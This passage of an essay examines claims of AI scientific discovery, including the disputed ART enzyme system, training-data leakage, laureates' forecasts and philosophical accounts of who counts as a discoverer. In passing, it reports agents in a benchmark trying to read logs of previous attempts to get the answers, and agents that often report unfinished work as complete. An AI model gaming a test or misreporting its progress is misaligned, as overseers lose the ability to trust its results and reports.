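These figures also show that finding no match in a literature search is weak evidence that a result is new. Suppose that 8 of every 13 sound results are already known, as they were here, and that a careful search catches 80 percent of the known ones. Out of 13 results, the search will catch about 6.4 known ones and miss 1.6, which will pass along with the 5 new ones. A result that passes therefore still has about a one in four chance of being old. Anyone who collects open problems automatically, as the developers of one system did by mining 51,000 papers, faces the same difficulty, because a paper that calls a question open will still call it open after someone has answered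 it.

### An enzyme system with repeats

In mathematics the earlier solution has usually been published, but a dispute in biology concerns unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

CRISPR is a defence that many bacteria have against phages. A bacterium keeps short pieces of DNA from past attackers between copies of a repeated sequence, in a stretch of DNA called the CRISPR array. It copies the pieces into RNA, and each RNA guides a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. Biologists turned this into a gene-editing tool by supplying their own guide RNAs.

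The new system is called ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction, and bacteria often use such enzymes to fight phages. ART occurs in "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes. It consists of a reverse transcriptase gene, a neighboring partner gene, and an array of evenly spaced repeats in units of about 200 DNA letters. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the arrays hold between 3 and 21 copies of the repeat, and that ART has none of the genes that normally accompany a CRISPR array. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA, which is why ART might be useful.

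### How the search ran

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they wanted agents to search DNA sequences. Databases of DNA from the environment double in size about every four years, so biologists search them with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance. These programs miss any oddity outside those features. An expert reading the raw sequence might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences.

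The team chose reverse transcriptases as a test case and gave Claude a single brief to find new systems built around them in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and did each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. They collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 protein families as possible partners, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

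The search took 949 agent sessions, hence the figure of "about 950 agents", and used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. That is few by current standards, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion output tokens, some 600 times as many.

An agent found ART during a side investigation, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It wrote that the repetition was visible "by eye". Before it reported the find, it worked out how many copies there were, checked whether any known system looked similar, and looked for earlier publications.

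Human scientists then took over. They do all the work in Anthropic's biology laboratory, which had been running quietly since the spring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). They found that the array is copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. In measurements others had already published from a phage that attacks *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless, so the array probably has a function. But Yoon and colleagues have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs. The summary of Anthropic's announcement, which was last changed on 28 October, still gives the function as unknown.

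### The biologist in Copenhagen

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that he had been working on the system for four years. His team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), which summarises the same interview, reports that he suspected Anthropic's discovery had drawn on his work.

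CNN reported on the dispute on 8 October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026) describes Mestre's comments to CNN. He used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private account. He said the overlap went beyond two groups studying similar proteins: "It is essentially the same finding." But he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the words "autonomous discovery" imply. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

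Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and Anthropic says only that Claude appears to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene. Mestre's account of the array and gene was unpublished, so no literature search could have found it. Anthropic released what was apparently the first public description on 23 September, and the team posted its preprint on the server bioRxiv on 11 October. In mid-October outsiders still could not compare the two sets of findings.

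So ART seems to be new to the public record, and scientists normally give priority to whoever publishes first. But if Mestre is right, it was not new to science. His claim is also relevant to the first counterfactual test, since a group in Copenhagen had apparently reached the same result by then. That group also used Claude, though, so nobody can say how far it would have got with ordinary software.

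### Whether Claude could have learned it from him

The same worry arose over Navier–Stokes, when OpenAI could not rule out that data derived from mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Storing a draft on a private account keeps it from other users, but the company may still be able to train on it, depending on the account's terms and settings. Whether the draft could have influenced Mythos 5 also depends on when it was stored and when the model was trained.

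The best evidence that Claude found the pattern for itself comes from the session transcripts. Yoon and colleagues examined them and found that an agent looked at the DNA and commented on the repeats before it searched the literature. The team also identified signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, and attributes the agent's behaviour to them. A model that was simply recalling Mestre's drafts would not have needed to see the repeats. But the transcripts can't exclude a weaker influence. Training on someone's notes might make a model slightly more inclined to look beside this enzyme, and once an agent has looked there, it can write down a good reason for what it found.

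Anthropic could test this by asking Mythos 5, without access to the database, what lies next to this family of enzymes in phage DNA. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, while a wrong one would be weaker evidence against it, since a model may recognise a pattern that it can't recall unprompted. With Mestre's permission, the company could also check whether his conversations were in the training data, and their dates would show how much he knew and when. Mestre could settle part of the question by publishing the drafts.

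### The other requirements

King's remaining requirements for a machine discovery are easier to judge than novelty. The machine does seem to have made a causal contribution, because the new part of the finding is the array and an agent spotted it. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, one of the scientists whose comments Recul collected, is less impressed. He says that such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them, and that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They decided to search among reverse transcriptases, a family known for useful and peculiar members, and that choice may have mattered a great deal. But the agents chose where to look within the family, and nobody had told them to look for repeats.

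The team documented the system's autonomy fairly well. They reported the brief, the running time and the number of sessions, and they kept transcripts. An outsider would also want to know whether the team had tried other briefs first and how people chose among the 19 reports. The computer search fits level 3 on King's scale, but the project as a whole is closer to level 2 because people did the experiments.

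There is good evidence for the pattern but little for anything else. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing. The team has published only a preprint, so the results have not been independently verified. However, anyone with the sequences can confirm that the repeats are there, and Mestre may be able to provide the best corroboration. If his drafts describe the same array and partner gene, and Claude did not learn of them from him, then two groups found the system separately, which would make the finding more secure but less new.

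Anthropic did worst at communicating the result faithfully. Yoon and colleagues are open about what they have not shown. But Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called ART a "Claude-led discovery" and raised the possibility of using it for gene editing, as Recul reports, though nobody has seen it edit anything. Reuters more carefully wrote "helped" in its headline, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) points out that the agents found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, not a new sequence, and that the comparison with CRISPR makes this sound more remarkable than it is. Some biologists were angry. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

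It is too early to judge repeatability from one search in one family of enzymes. If several of the other 18 reports also lead to something, the case will be much stronger than it is with ART alone.

A prize would depend on a result's importance, which is not on King's list of seven. Japanese researchers came across the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and the 2020 chemistry Nobel went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for turning the system into an editing tool. ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987. People have also taken such finds further without language models. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how the group of Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, searched for relatives of the CRISPR enzyme Cas9, starting from one of its structural features. The group found a system called TIGR-Tas, which also has CRISPR-like repeats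 and occurs mostly in phages, and established that RNA guides it. Zhang called ART "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study.

### What would help

The easiest remedy is a better literature search, and agents are good at it. GPT-5's ten Erdős "solutions" were useful to Bloom once everybody understood that they were existing results found in the literature. But searches miss papers behind paywalls, results in unfamiliar notation, and anything unpublished. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what "new" can mean when agents can't read part of the literature, and they do not claim that everything their own agents produced is new. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 percent of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

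Specialists know things that aren't in any database, because they referee papers, examine theses and hear about unfinished work at conferences. Someone who works on bacterial reverse transcriptases might well have known that a group in Copenhagen had spent years on them. Anthropic could have asked a few such people before announcing ART, though this would have taken a week or two and meant giving up some secrecy. OpenAI has set up something similar in mathematics, announcing an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on how to assess and communicate new results. This works for a handful of important claims, but there are not enough specialists to check 722 manuscripts or the output of every laboratory with a subscription.

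Another approach is to test the system on results that nobody has published. CASP, the contest that AlphaFold won, has always worked this way, and Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* cites it as a model for evaluating AI on problems that people can't solve by intuition. The team behind Kosmos did something related when it repeated an analysis with models trained before the answer appeared online. A system that passes such a test can find things it has not read, but passing doesn't show whether a particular later claim is new. These tests are also getting harder to run, because researchers now draft papers and analyse data with the same models they might want to test, so the developer may already have received an unpublished result.

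The most direct remedy would be to disclose the training data. Readers could check the AlphaFold team's claims about unfamiliar proteins because the training structures came from a public archive with a stated cut-off date. Companies that build the leading language models don't publish their training texts, for commercial and legal reasons, and they could not publish users' private conversations in any case. An auditor could search the data on behalf of outsiders without releasing it, which would have helped in both the ART and Navier–Stokes disputes. The Allen Institute for AI does publish the training data for its open OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. But the tool would miss an idea that a model had reworded or moved from one field to another.

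## Choosing important problems, and the forecasts

A result can be correct and new and still matter to very few people. Adam's 12 findings about yeast genes and the obscure Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's system solved are examples. A prize-level result also needs a question worth asking, someone who understands what the answer means, and consequences for other people's work. Mathematicians publish lists of the problems they care about, so a machine that proves a famous conjecture doesn't have to work out whether the conjecture matters. Biologists and chemists have big questions too, but it is rarely clear exactly what would count as an answer.

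### The Vikings and Columbus

In *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, Grove (2026) put that question to several laureates in July. Stefan Hell, who shared the 2014 chemistry prize for microscopes that resolve finer detail than light was thought to allow, answered that finding something is only part of a discovery. The discoverer also has to recognise that the finding is worthwhile and show how it will change science. Hell gave the example of Leif Erikson, who reputedly reached America almost 500 years before Columbus. The Vikings reported it at home, but the world changed only after Columbus. Hell therefore expects AI to produce all sorts of answers but not a cure for cancer, because a person will have to understand which answer is right, confirm it in the laboratory and make its importance known.

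The comparison supports only part of this. It shows that a great discovery needs consequences, but the discoverer needn't foresee them, and they can depend on what other people are able to do with the discovery. Columbus was looking for a route to Asia and went on believing he had found one, so he didn't recognise what he had discovered either. Spain had the ships, money and motive to go back, and the Norse had much less of all three.

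Nobel committees have rewarded people who needed others to explain their finding. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint hiss in a radio antenna in New Jersey that persisted even after they cleaned out the pigeon droppings. Physicists at Princeton, who were preparing to look for radiation left over from the Big Bang, told them what it probably was. Penzias and Wilson shared in the 1978 physics prize, while Robert Dicke, who led the Princeton group, never won one. Penzias and Wilson did make the smaller judgement that the hiss was real and needed explaining, which is the kind of judgement Adam failed to make about the gene BCY1.

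In other cases, the discovery lies in recognising what a result means. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. If the Earth moved through it, the two halves of the beam should have taken slightly different times, but Michelson and Morley found no difference. Many physicists, including Michelson, assumed that the ether's effects were hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected signal. In 1905 Albert Einstein's special relativity made the ether unnecessary. Einstein gets the credit for relativity, while Michelson won the 1907 physics prize for his precision instruments and the measurements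 he made with them.

Recognition is therefore inseparable from a discovery that is a new interpretation of known facts. When the discovery is a new fact, such as a hiss in an antenna or a compound that kills a parasite, other people can work out much of its meaning later. Hell's argument is strong against crediting a machine with a new interpretation, but weaker against crediting it with a new fact. Automated laboratories and the machine's owners could probably do his other two tasks, confirming a result in the laboratory and making it known.

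### Whether a machine can recognise importance

Historical cases can test whether a language model can pick the more important interpretation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind on a model with 20 billion weights. The model saw pairs of rival explanations and had to identify the reinterpretation in each, meaning the one that changed how scientists understood the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether. Another was Dan Shechtman's quasicrystals, whose atoms form a pattern crystallographers had thought impossible, and Linus Pauling's claim that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The third was dark energy, which makes the universe expand faster and faster, and the idea that grey dust was dimming distant supernovae. The discoveries of quasicrystals and dark energy each won a Nobel Prize in 2011. The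 experiment also included two invented pairs as controls.

With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials. When the experimenters replaced every name, it chose correctly 48 percent of the time when given statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data, and 53 percent without them. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model still did well only on the relativity case, which it got right 100 percent of the time, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−½) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

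The experiment tested only one small model on five cases, and current models are much stronger. But it shows how easily a model trained on accounts of the history can appear to have scientific judgement. The controls are also a reminder that calling Pauling's explanation the wrong one relies on hindsight.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) avoids part of this problem. Its system reads only papers published before a certain date, looks for conflicts in their evidence, and turns them into research questions. The evaluation scores each question by what the field did over the next five years. Using real outcomes is better than asking experts or another language model which questions seem promising.

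It also rewards a machine for predicting what scientists will work on, rather than for finding what they should work on. Very few people studied the CRISPR repeats in the first five years after their discovery in 1987. A machine that proposed studying the repeats' function in 1988 would have scored badly, even though this was one of the best questions in biology.

### What the laureates expect

The other laureates who spoke to Grove disagreed mostly about how far the recent progress will go. Michael Levitt said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague. He expects all experiments to be automated in less than ten years, with graduate students designing them at a computer instead of pipetting. Craig Mello, a 2006 medicine laureate, went further and said AI might eventually run whole research programmes with no human input, especially if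 it had a robot body. It could then take on questions as large as how life began.

Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize for porous crystals that can soak up water or carbon dioxide, is enthusiastic about AI because it sped up his group's work. Making a crystal that absorbs carbon dioxide straight from the air used to take his field three to ten years. His group gave ChatGPT a page and a half about the chemistry and the accuracy checks it needed. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but the group would never have thought of a few of them. Within two weeks, after three rounds of experiments, the group had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported.

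Even so, Yaghi does not expect AI to matter more than people to prize-winning research in his lifetime. He argues that when answers become plentiful, finding the right question becomes the hard part, and that people cope with chaos far more flexibly than computers do. The first point is persuasive, but the second is harder to reconcile with his own example, in which the machine came up with some of the ideas after people supplied the page and a half that made them possible.

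Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize for a method of reading DNA, was the most sceptical. He said that models learn from scientific papers, some of which contain errors or made-up results, and that people then accept the output as truth. He also said that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something outside the hypothesis. If everyone asks the same models what to study, researchers could converge on the same narrow questions. A young scientist at the Lindau meeting said that some of her peers felt pressure to test hypotheses from AI instead of following riskier ideas.

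Errors in the literature mislead people too, so Gilbert's first reason isn't specific to machines. His point about unexpected results is stronger, and Adam's handling of BCY1 supports it. But that point applies to machines that can test only the hypothesis they started with, whereas the agent that noticed the ART repeats wasn't looking for them.

Karl Deisseroth and Georg Nagel shared the 2026 medicine prize with Peter Hegemann for optogenetics, a way of controlling nerve cells with light. Both gave their views on AI on 6 December, at the start of Nobel Week. According to Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), Nagel said that people still have to interpret AI's answers and check whether they are true. Deisseroth said he understands things by writing his own text, and he warned against leaving the understanding to machines. But he was also optimistic,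 because once people know that a thing can be understood, they can take the time to understand it. That is nearly the opposite of Tao's worry that a machine's solution to a famous problem might end the search for ideas. The Riemann proof will be a good test of which of them is right.

### Asking a model for a theory from its future

To show originality like Einstein's, a machine would have to reach a theory that nobody had told it about. Demis Hassabis proposed a direct test of this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*). Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental task as well as people can.

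Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, had argued a month earlier that today's models would fail. In *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he divides reasoning into induction, deduction and abduction. Induction draws general rules from many examples, and by abduction he means inventing the premises of a new theory. King's yeast robot used deduction and abduction, but it could only form hypotheses that its model could already express. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce premises. He thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but that it lacks something like Einstein's ability to imagine an observer in a falling lift. He suggests adding models that simulate the physical world.

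Some leaps start from more data. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies to Zahavy with the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies, so Planck had a clear failure to explain, while Einstein had nothing as obvious. A machine that looks for failures might therefore make a leap like Planck's well before it could make one like Einstein's.

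The training cut-off date also matters a great deal. Einstein published the main idea behind the falling lift in 1907, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. The training data of a model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore include the step that Zahavy thinks it couldn't take. The model would still need to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until 1915, but its success would be compatible with most of Zahavy's argument. A 1906 cut-off would make the test much harder.

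Researchers have already tried versions of the experiment. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and asked it about evidence that led to quantum theory and relativity. His prompts described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It usually failed, and much of its output imitated the style of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

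In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger attempt, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They want to see whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. So far they have tested something simpler, whether a model trained only on text from before digital computers can learn to program from a few examples. It barely can, and all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, it changed a plus to a minus to turn a program that encodes text by shifting letters into one that decodes it.

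Keeping later information out of the training data proved difficult. Libraries misdate books, and editors add modern introductions to old ones. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out anachronisms, but talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used Claude to judge talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which gave it some modern habits. Modern software transcribes scanned pages with fewer mistakes than older software but sometimes inserts modern facts.

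Testing for leaks is difficult because an event may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't recall it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) therefore tests historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, measuring both whether a model can recall each event and how improbable it rates the description.

The failures are weak evidence about what a strong model could do. In April, Levine and colleagues knew of no historical model larger than talkie, and they estimated that all the old text they could collect would be enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be far weaker than those that proved theorems in 2026, so the experiment can't yet show whether the failures reflect a limit of language models in general or only of small ones. If the experiment succeeded, critics could still suspect that later text had leaked into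 the training data.

An alternative is to test models on invented physics, whose laws they can't have read about. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes this approach, splitting the path from observations to a theory such as Newton's or Einstein's into four steps and testing each one separately. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has built a test in which agents must find the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents that could see logs of previous attempts sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules, so the experimenters have to guard against leaks here too.

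Results with simulated planets show why predicting well is not enough. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of finding the law of gravity. Newton's theory was much more valuable than Kepler's laws because a single law covered every system, and he could also apply it to tides and comets.

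Results from ordinary research are mixed as well. *InquiTree* (2026) gave agents research tasks based on 30 papers and found that they did worse on papers published after their training data ended, as one would expect if they partly remembered the older ones. This suggests giving less weight to any test that uses published work. But in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, and Mullainathan, whose planetary experiment sceptics often cite, called the result real conceptual progress. He said the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though it still drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

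### Why more ideas may not mean faster science

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, argues that agents can now generate many hypotheses easily, but testing them in the experimental sciences remains slow and costly. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they are expensive and still at an early stage, and they don't make cells divide or reactions finish any faster.

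Suppose a project takes ten years, one to find the right hypothesis and nine to test it. If AI makes the first step a hundred times faster, that step takes less than four days, but the project still takes just over nine years, about 10 percent less than before. Halving the testing time instead would save four and a half years.

Having a hundred times as many hypotheses doesn't help much either. If a laboratory can test ten a year and one in 50 is true, it will wait five years on average for a success, whether the list holds a hundred candidates or ten thousand. Better hypotheses do help, since the average wait would fall to a year if AI raised the share of true ones to one in ten. The slow rate of testing is also the practical difficulty with Kitano's hope of testing every possible hypothesis. At ten a year, testing ten thousand would take a thousand years.

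A lot depends on whether machines choose better than specialists do. Google DeepMind gives an example from Gary Peltz of Stanford, who was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring (fibrosis). Peltz picked two drugs from his own knowledge of the literature, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the two successes had fallen at random among the five drugs, both would have been on Co-Scientist's list 30 percent of the time.

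Tests in a dish are also the quick part. A new drug then has to pass safety studies and several rounds of clinical trials, which usually take years, and most candidates fail. The trials need patients, doctors and hospitals, and AI does not increase the supply of any of these. Diseases that develop slowly, such as Alzheimer's, add further delay because doctors have to wait to see whether treated patients do better.

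Governments and companies are funding more capacity to test hypotheses. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories, and Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test ideas from Co-Scientist. This is far less than companies spend on computing for AI, so over the next few years the number of hypotheses will probably grow much faster than the capacity to test them.

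Most of this does not apply to mathematics. In February 2026 mathematicians set ten previously unpublished research problems, and Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Thang Luong, who led that work, still expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them.

### The forecasts

Few people have put a date on a prize-level discovery by a machine, and those who have do not all mean the same thing.

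| Who | When | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroaki Kitano | 2016 and 2021 | AI that makes Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, as a goal |
| Ross King | October 2025 | AI good enough to win Nobel Prizes almost certain, in 10 to 50 years |
| Sam Rodriques, FutureHouse | October 2025 | A discovery worthy of a Nobel by 2030 at the latest |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI in five to ten years at the earliest |
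| Michael Levitt | July 2026 | All experiments automated in under ten years |
| Omar Yaghi | July 2026 | AI not more significant than people to prize-winning research in his lifetime |

heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports Hassabis's forecast, which is relevant because his definition of AGI includes the general-relativity test. King's range runs from 2035 to 2075, so it can't be shown wrong for a long time. Rodriques's forecast is the easiest to check, at least in principle. He expects the breakthrough in materials science or in diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. All these forecasts concern the discovery, not the award, which could follow many years later.

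The sceptics quoted in the same October 2025 Scientific American article gave reasons for their doubts but no dates. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks that machines without lived experience of the world will struggle to ask fresh questions. Yolanda Gil, who helped launch the Nobel Turing Challenge, said that prize-level discoveries would remain distant if language models kept drawing attention away from other kinds of AI, such as systems that evaluate and adjust their own reasoning.

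Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI and his colleagues tested 57 agents, which completed individual research tasks about 70 percent of the time but whole projects only 1 percent of the time. This gap may be smaller than it seems. If a project has 13 steps and each succeeds independently 70 percent of the time, the whole project succeeds about 1 percent of the time, since 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01. If each step succeeded 95 percent of the time, the project would succeed about half the time. Moderate improvements in reliability can therefore make nearly useless agents useful in a short period, which is one way forecasts based on a current failure rate go wrong.

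Forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests have often been too low, and even superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, have underestimated its progress. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. By July 2026, according to Google DeepMind, leading models were outperforming human experts on it.

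Predictions about discovery itself have a shorter record. In 2023, the annual State of AI report predicted that self-improving agents would far outperform earlier systems in a complex environment, and later marked that as a miss. Its 2024 prediction, that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist, came true. In 2025 it predicted that agents would make a meaningful discovery from hypothesis to paper. Under the rules in State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?*, people may choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but they may not supply the central idea, and independent scientists have to take the result seriously. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications fall just short because people chose the question. ART fits the rules better, since people named only a family of enzymes and an agent noticed the repeats,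 but human biologists designed the experiments and nobody knows yet what the system does.

The past underestimates are a good reason to move most of the dates in the table earlier, though not all by the same amount. FrontierMath results and the 2026 proofs suggest that AI reasoning has improved very quickly. A prize in chemistry or medicine also depends on laboratories and trials, which have not sped up nearly as much. If an AI proposed a new drug for Parkinson's disease today, doctors could hardly know by 2030 whether it slowed the disease. Rodriques's forecast is more likely to come true through a new material, because a laboratory can make and measure one in a few weeks, as Yaghi's did.

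## Deciding who made the discovery

The forecasts assume that people will recognize an AI's discovery. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) instead predicted that researchers would exchange ideas with language models so often that nobody could work out afterwards how much credit, if any, the models deserved. It also thought an indisputable result was unlikely to come soon. The proofs of 2026 have since shown otherwise, but the prediction about credit has held up. A good log can show that Claude set the length of the chain in the Riemann proof, but whether that makes Claude a discoverer depends on how people define the term.

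### Whether a discoverer has to understand

Many philosophers think today's AI can't discover anything because it lacks the necessary mental abilities. The philosophers Duede and Friedman call this view cognitivism and argue against it in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*.

In 1974 farmers digging a well in China struck pieces of the Terracotta Army, and archaeologists then worked out what the pieces were. In 2004 palaeontologists who had searched Arctic rocks for years found Tiktaalik, a fossil animal partway between fish and four-legged land animals. Most people would say that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and the farmers didn't. The cognitivist explanation is that the palaeontologists knew what was missing from the fossil record, where it was likely to be and what it should look like.

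Cognitivists differ over which ability matters most. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini requires that a finding express the finder's competence in the field, and that the finder have some insight into that competence. Marta Halina stresses general understanding, and gives AlphaGo as an example of a system without it, since it excelled at Go but couldn't play any other game. With language models, nobody can tell whether an answer came from sound reasoning or an accident of the training data, even from the reasons the model gives.

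Duede and Friedman reply that this last argument justifies only suspending judgement about machines. The argument also applies to people, who often can't say how an idea came to them.

Their main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967 she was a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope, and she noticed "scruff" on its paper charts that didn't look like the rest of the sky. She couldn't explain it or say whether it conflicted with any theory. She collected more data and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source turned out to be the first known pulsar. Hewish shared the 1974 physics prize and Bell Burnell did not, which many people still consider an injustice. Those people would have no grounds for that view if a discoverer needed a command of astrophysics.

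Bell Burnell's competence complicates the example, though it was competence with an instrument more than with a theory. She had helped to build the telescope, had read enough of its charts to recognise ordinary interference, and saw that the signal kept time with the stars. A cognitivist could lower the requirement to that level and still count her as a discoverer, but it would then be hard to exclude the agent that found the ART repeats, which responded to an oddity in much the same way.

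Lack of general understanding has also become a weak reason for excluding machines, since a model that can both prove theorems in number theory and calculate particle collisions can hardly be called narrow. Current agents still seem to have poor insight into their own abilities, since they often report unfinished work as complete. Duede and Friedman reply that Bell Burnell's only relevant insight at first may have been that she didn't know what to think.

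### Closing a gap in what people know

Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is whoever reveals or bridges a gap in what people know. Bell Burnell revealed a gap, because no theory or expectation at the time covered what she saw. The discovery of Tiktaalik bridged a gap that biologists had already described. The farmers did neither, since they were digging for water and it took archaeologists to show that the fragments raised a question. A discoverer can be lucky on this account. Hewish could have given the charts to another student, but Bell Burnell was the one who responded to the odd signal.

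Duede and Friedman's example of a machine discoverer is an earlier Google DeepMind system of the same kind as AlphaEvolve. It worked on bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows what is coming next. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and two open bins have 42 and 70 units of room. The usual "best fit" rule chooses the tighter bin and leaves 2 units that will probably never be filled. After about a million rounds, the system produced a new rule that packs tightly but tends to avoid leaving such small gaps. Duede and Friedman conclude that the system discovered the rule, because its builders couldn't have found it alone.

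The account doesn't easily explain why a calculator isn't a discoverer too. Duede and Friedman say that a calculator only speeds up work on problems that people can already solve in principle. But people could also, in principle, have written and scored a million packing rules. The difference seems to be that someone gives the calculator its method, whereas the language model wrote the packing rule itself. Adding this distinction brings the account close to King's requirement that the machine supply a deciding step.

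The Riemann proof is a harder test of both theories than any of these examples. Kevin Buzzard said of it, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Even Alpöge couldn't explain the whole argument, and he considered the unpublished prose draft "slop" (Cutts 2026, *AI is turning math into a science*). If a discoverer has to be able to explain the finding, then as of 20 November nobody had discovered that the Riemann hypothesis is true. That conclusion is awkward, because mathematicians did learn something that week that they had wanted to know since 1859.

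On the gap account, there were two gaps in knowledge, whether the hypothesis is true and why. Alpöge and Claude closed the first by establishing that it is true. The second is still open, and whoever closes it will also have made a discovery. This account describes the situation much better, but it doesn't determine closing which gap deserves the bigger reward.

Scientists who heard Duede and Friedman's argument raised a different objection, that a discoverer needs some standing in the scientific community, such as being trusted by others or able to answer their questions. Duede and Friedman admit that most AI systems lack this, but doubt that it is essential. They cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who was ostracised for his finding that handwashing prevented deadly infections in maternity wards. Semmelweis was a doctor, so he had some standing, and they have to imagine a complete outsider to finish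 the argument.

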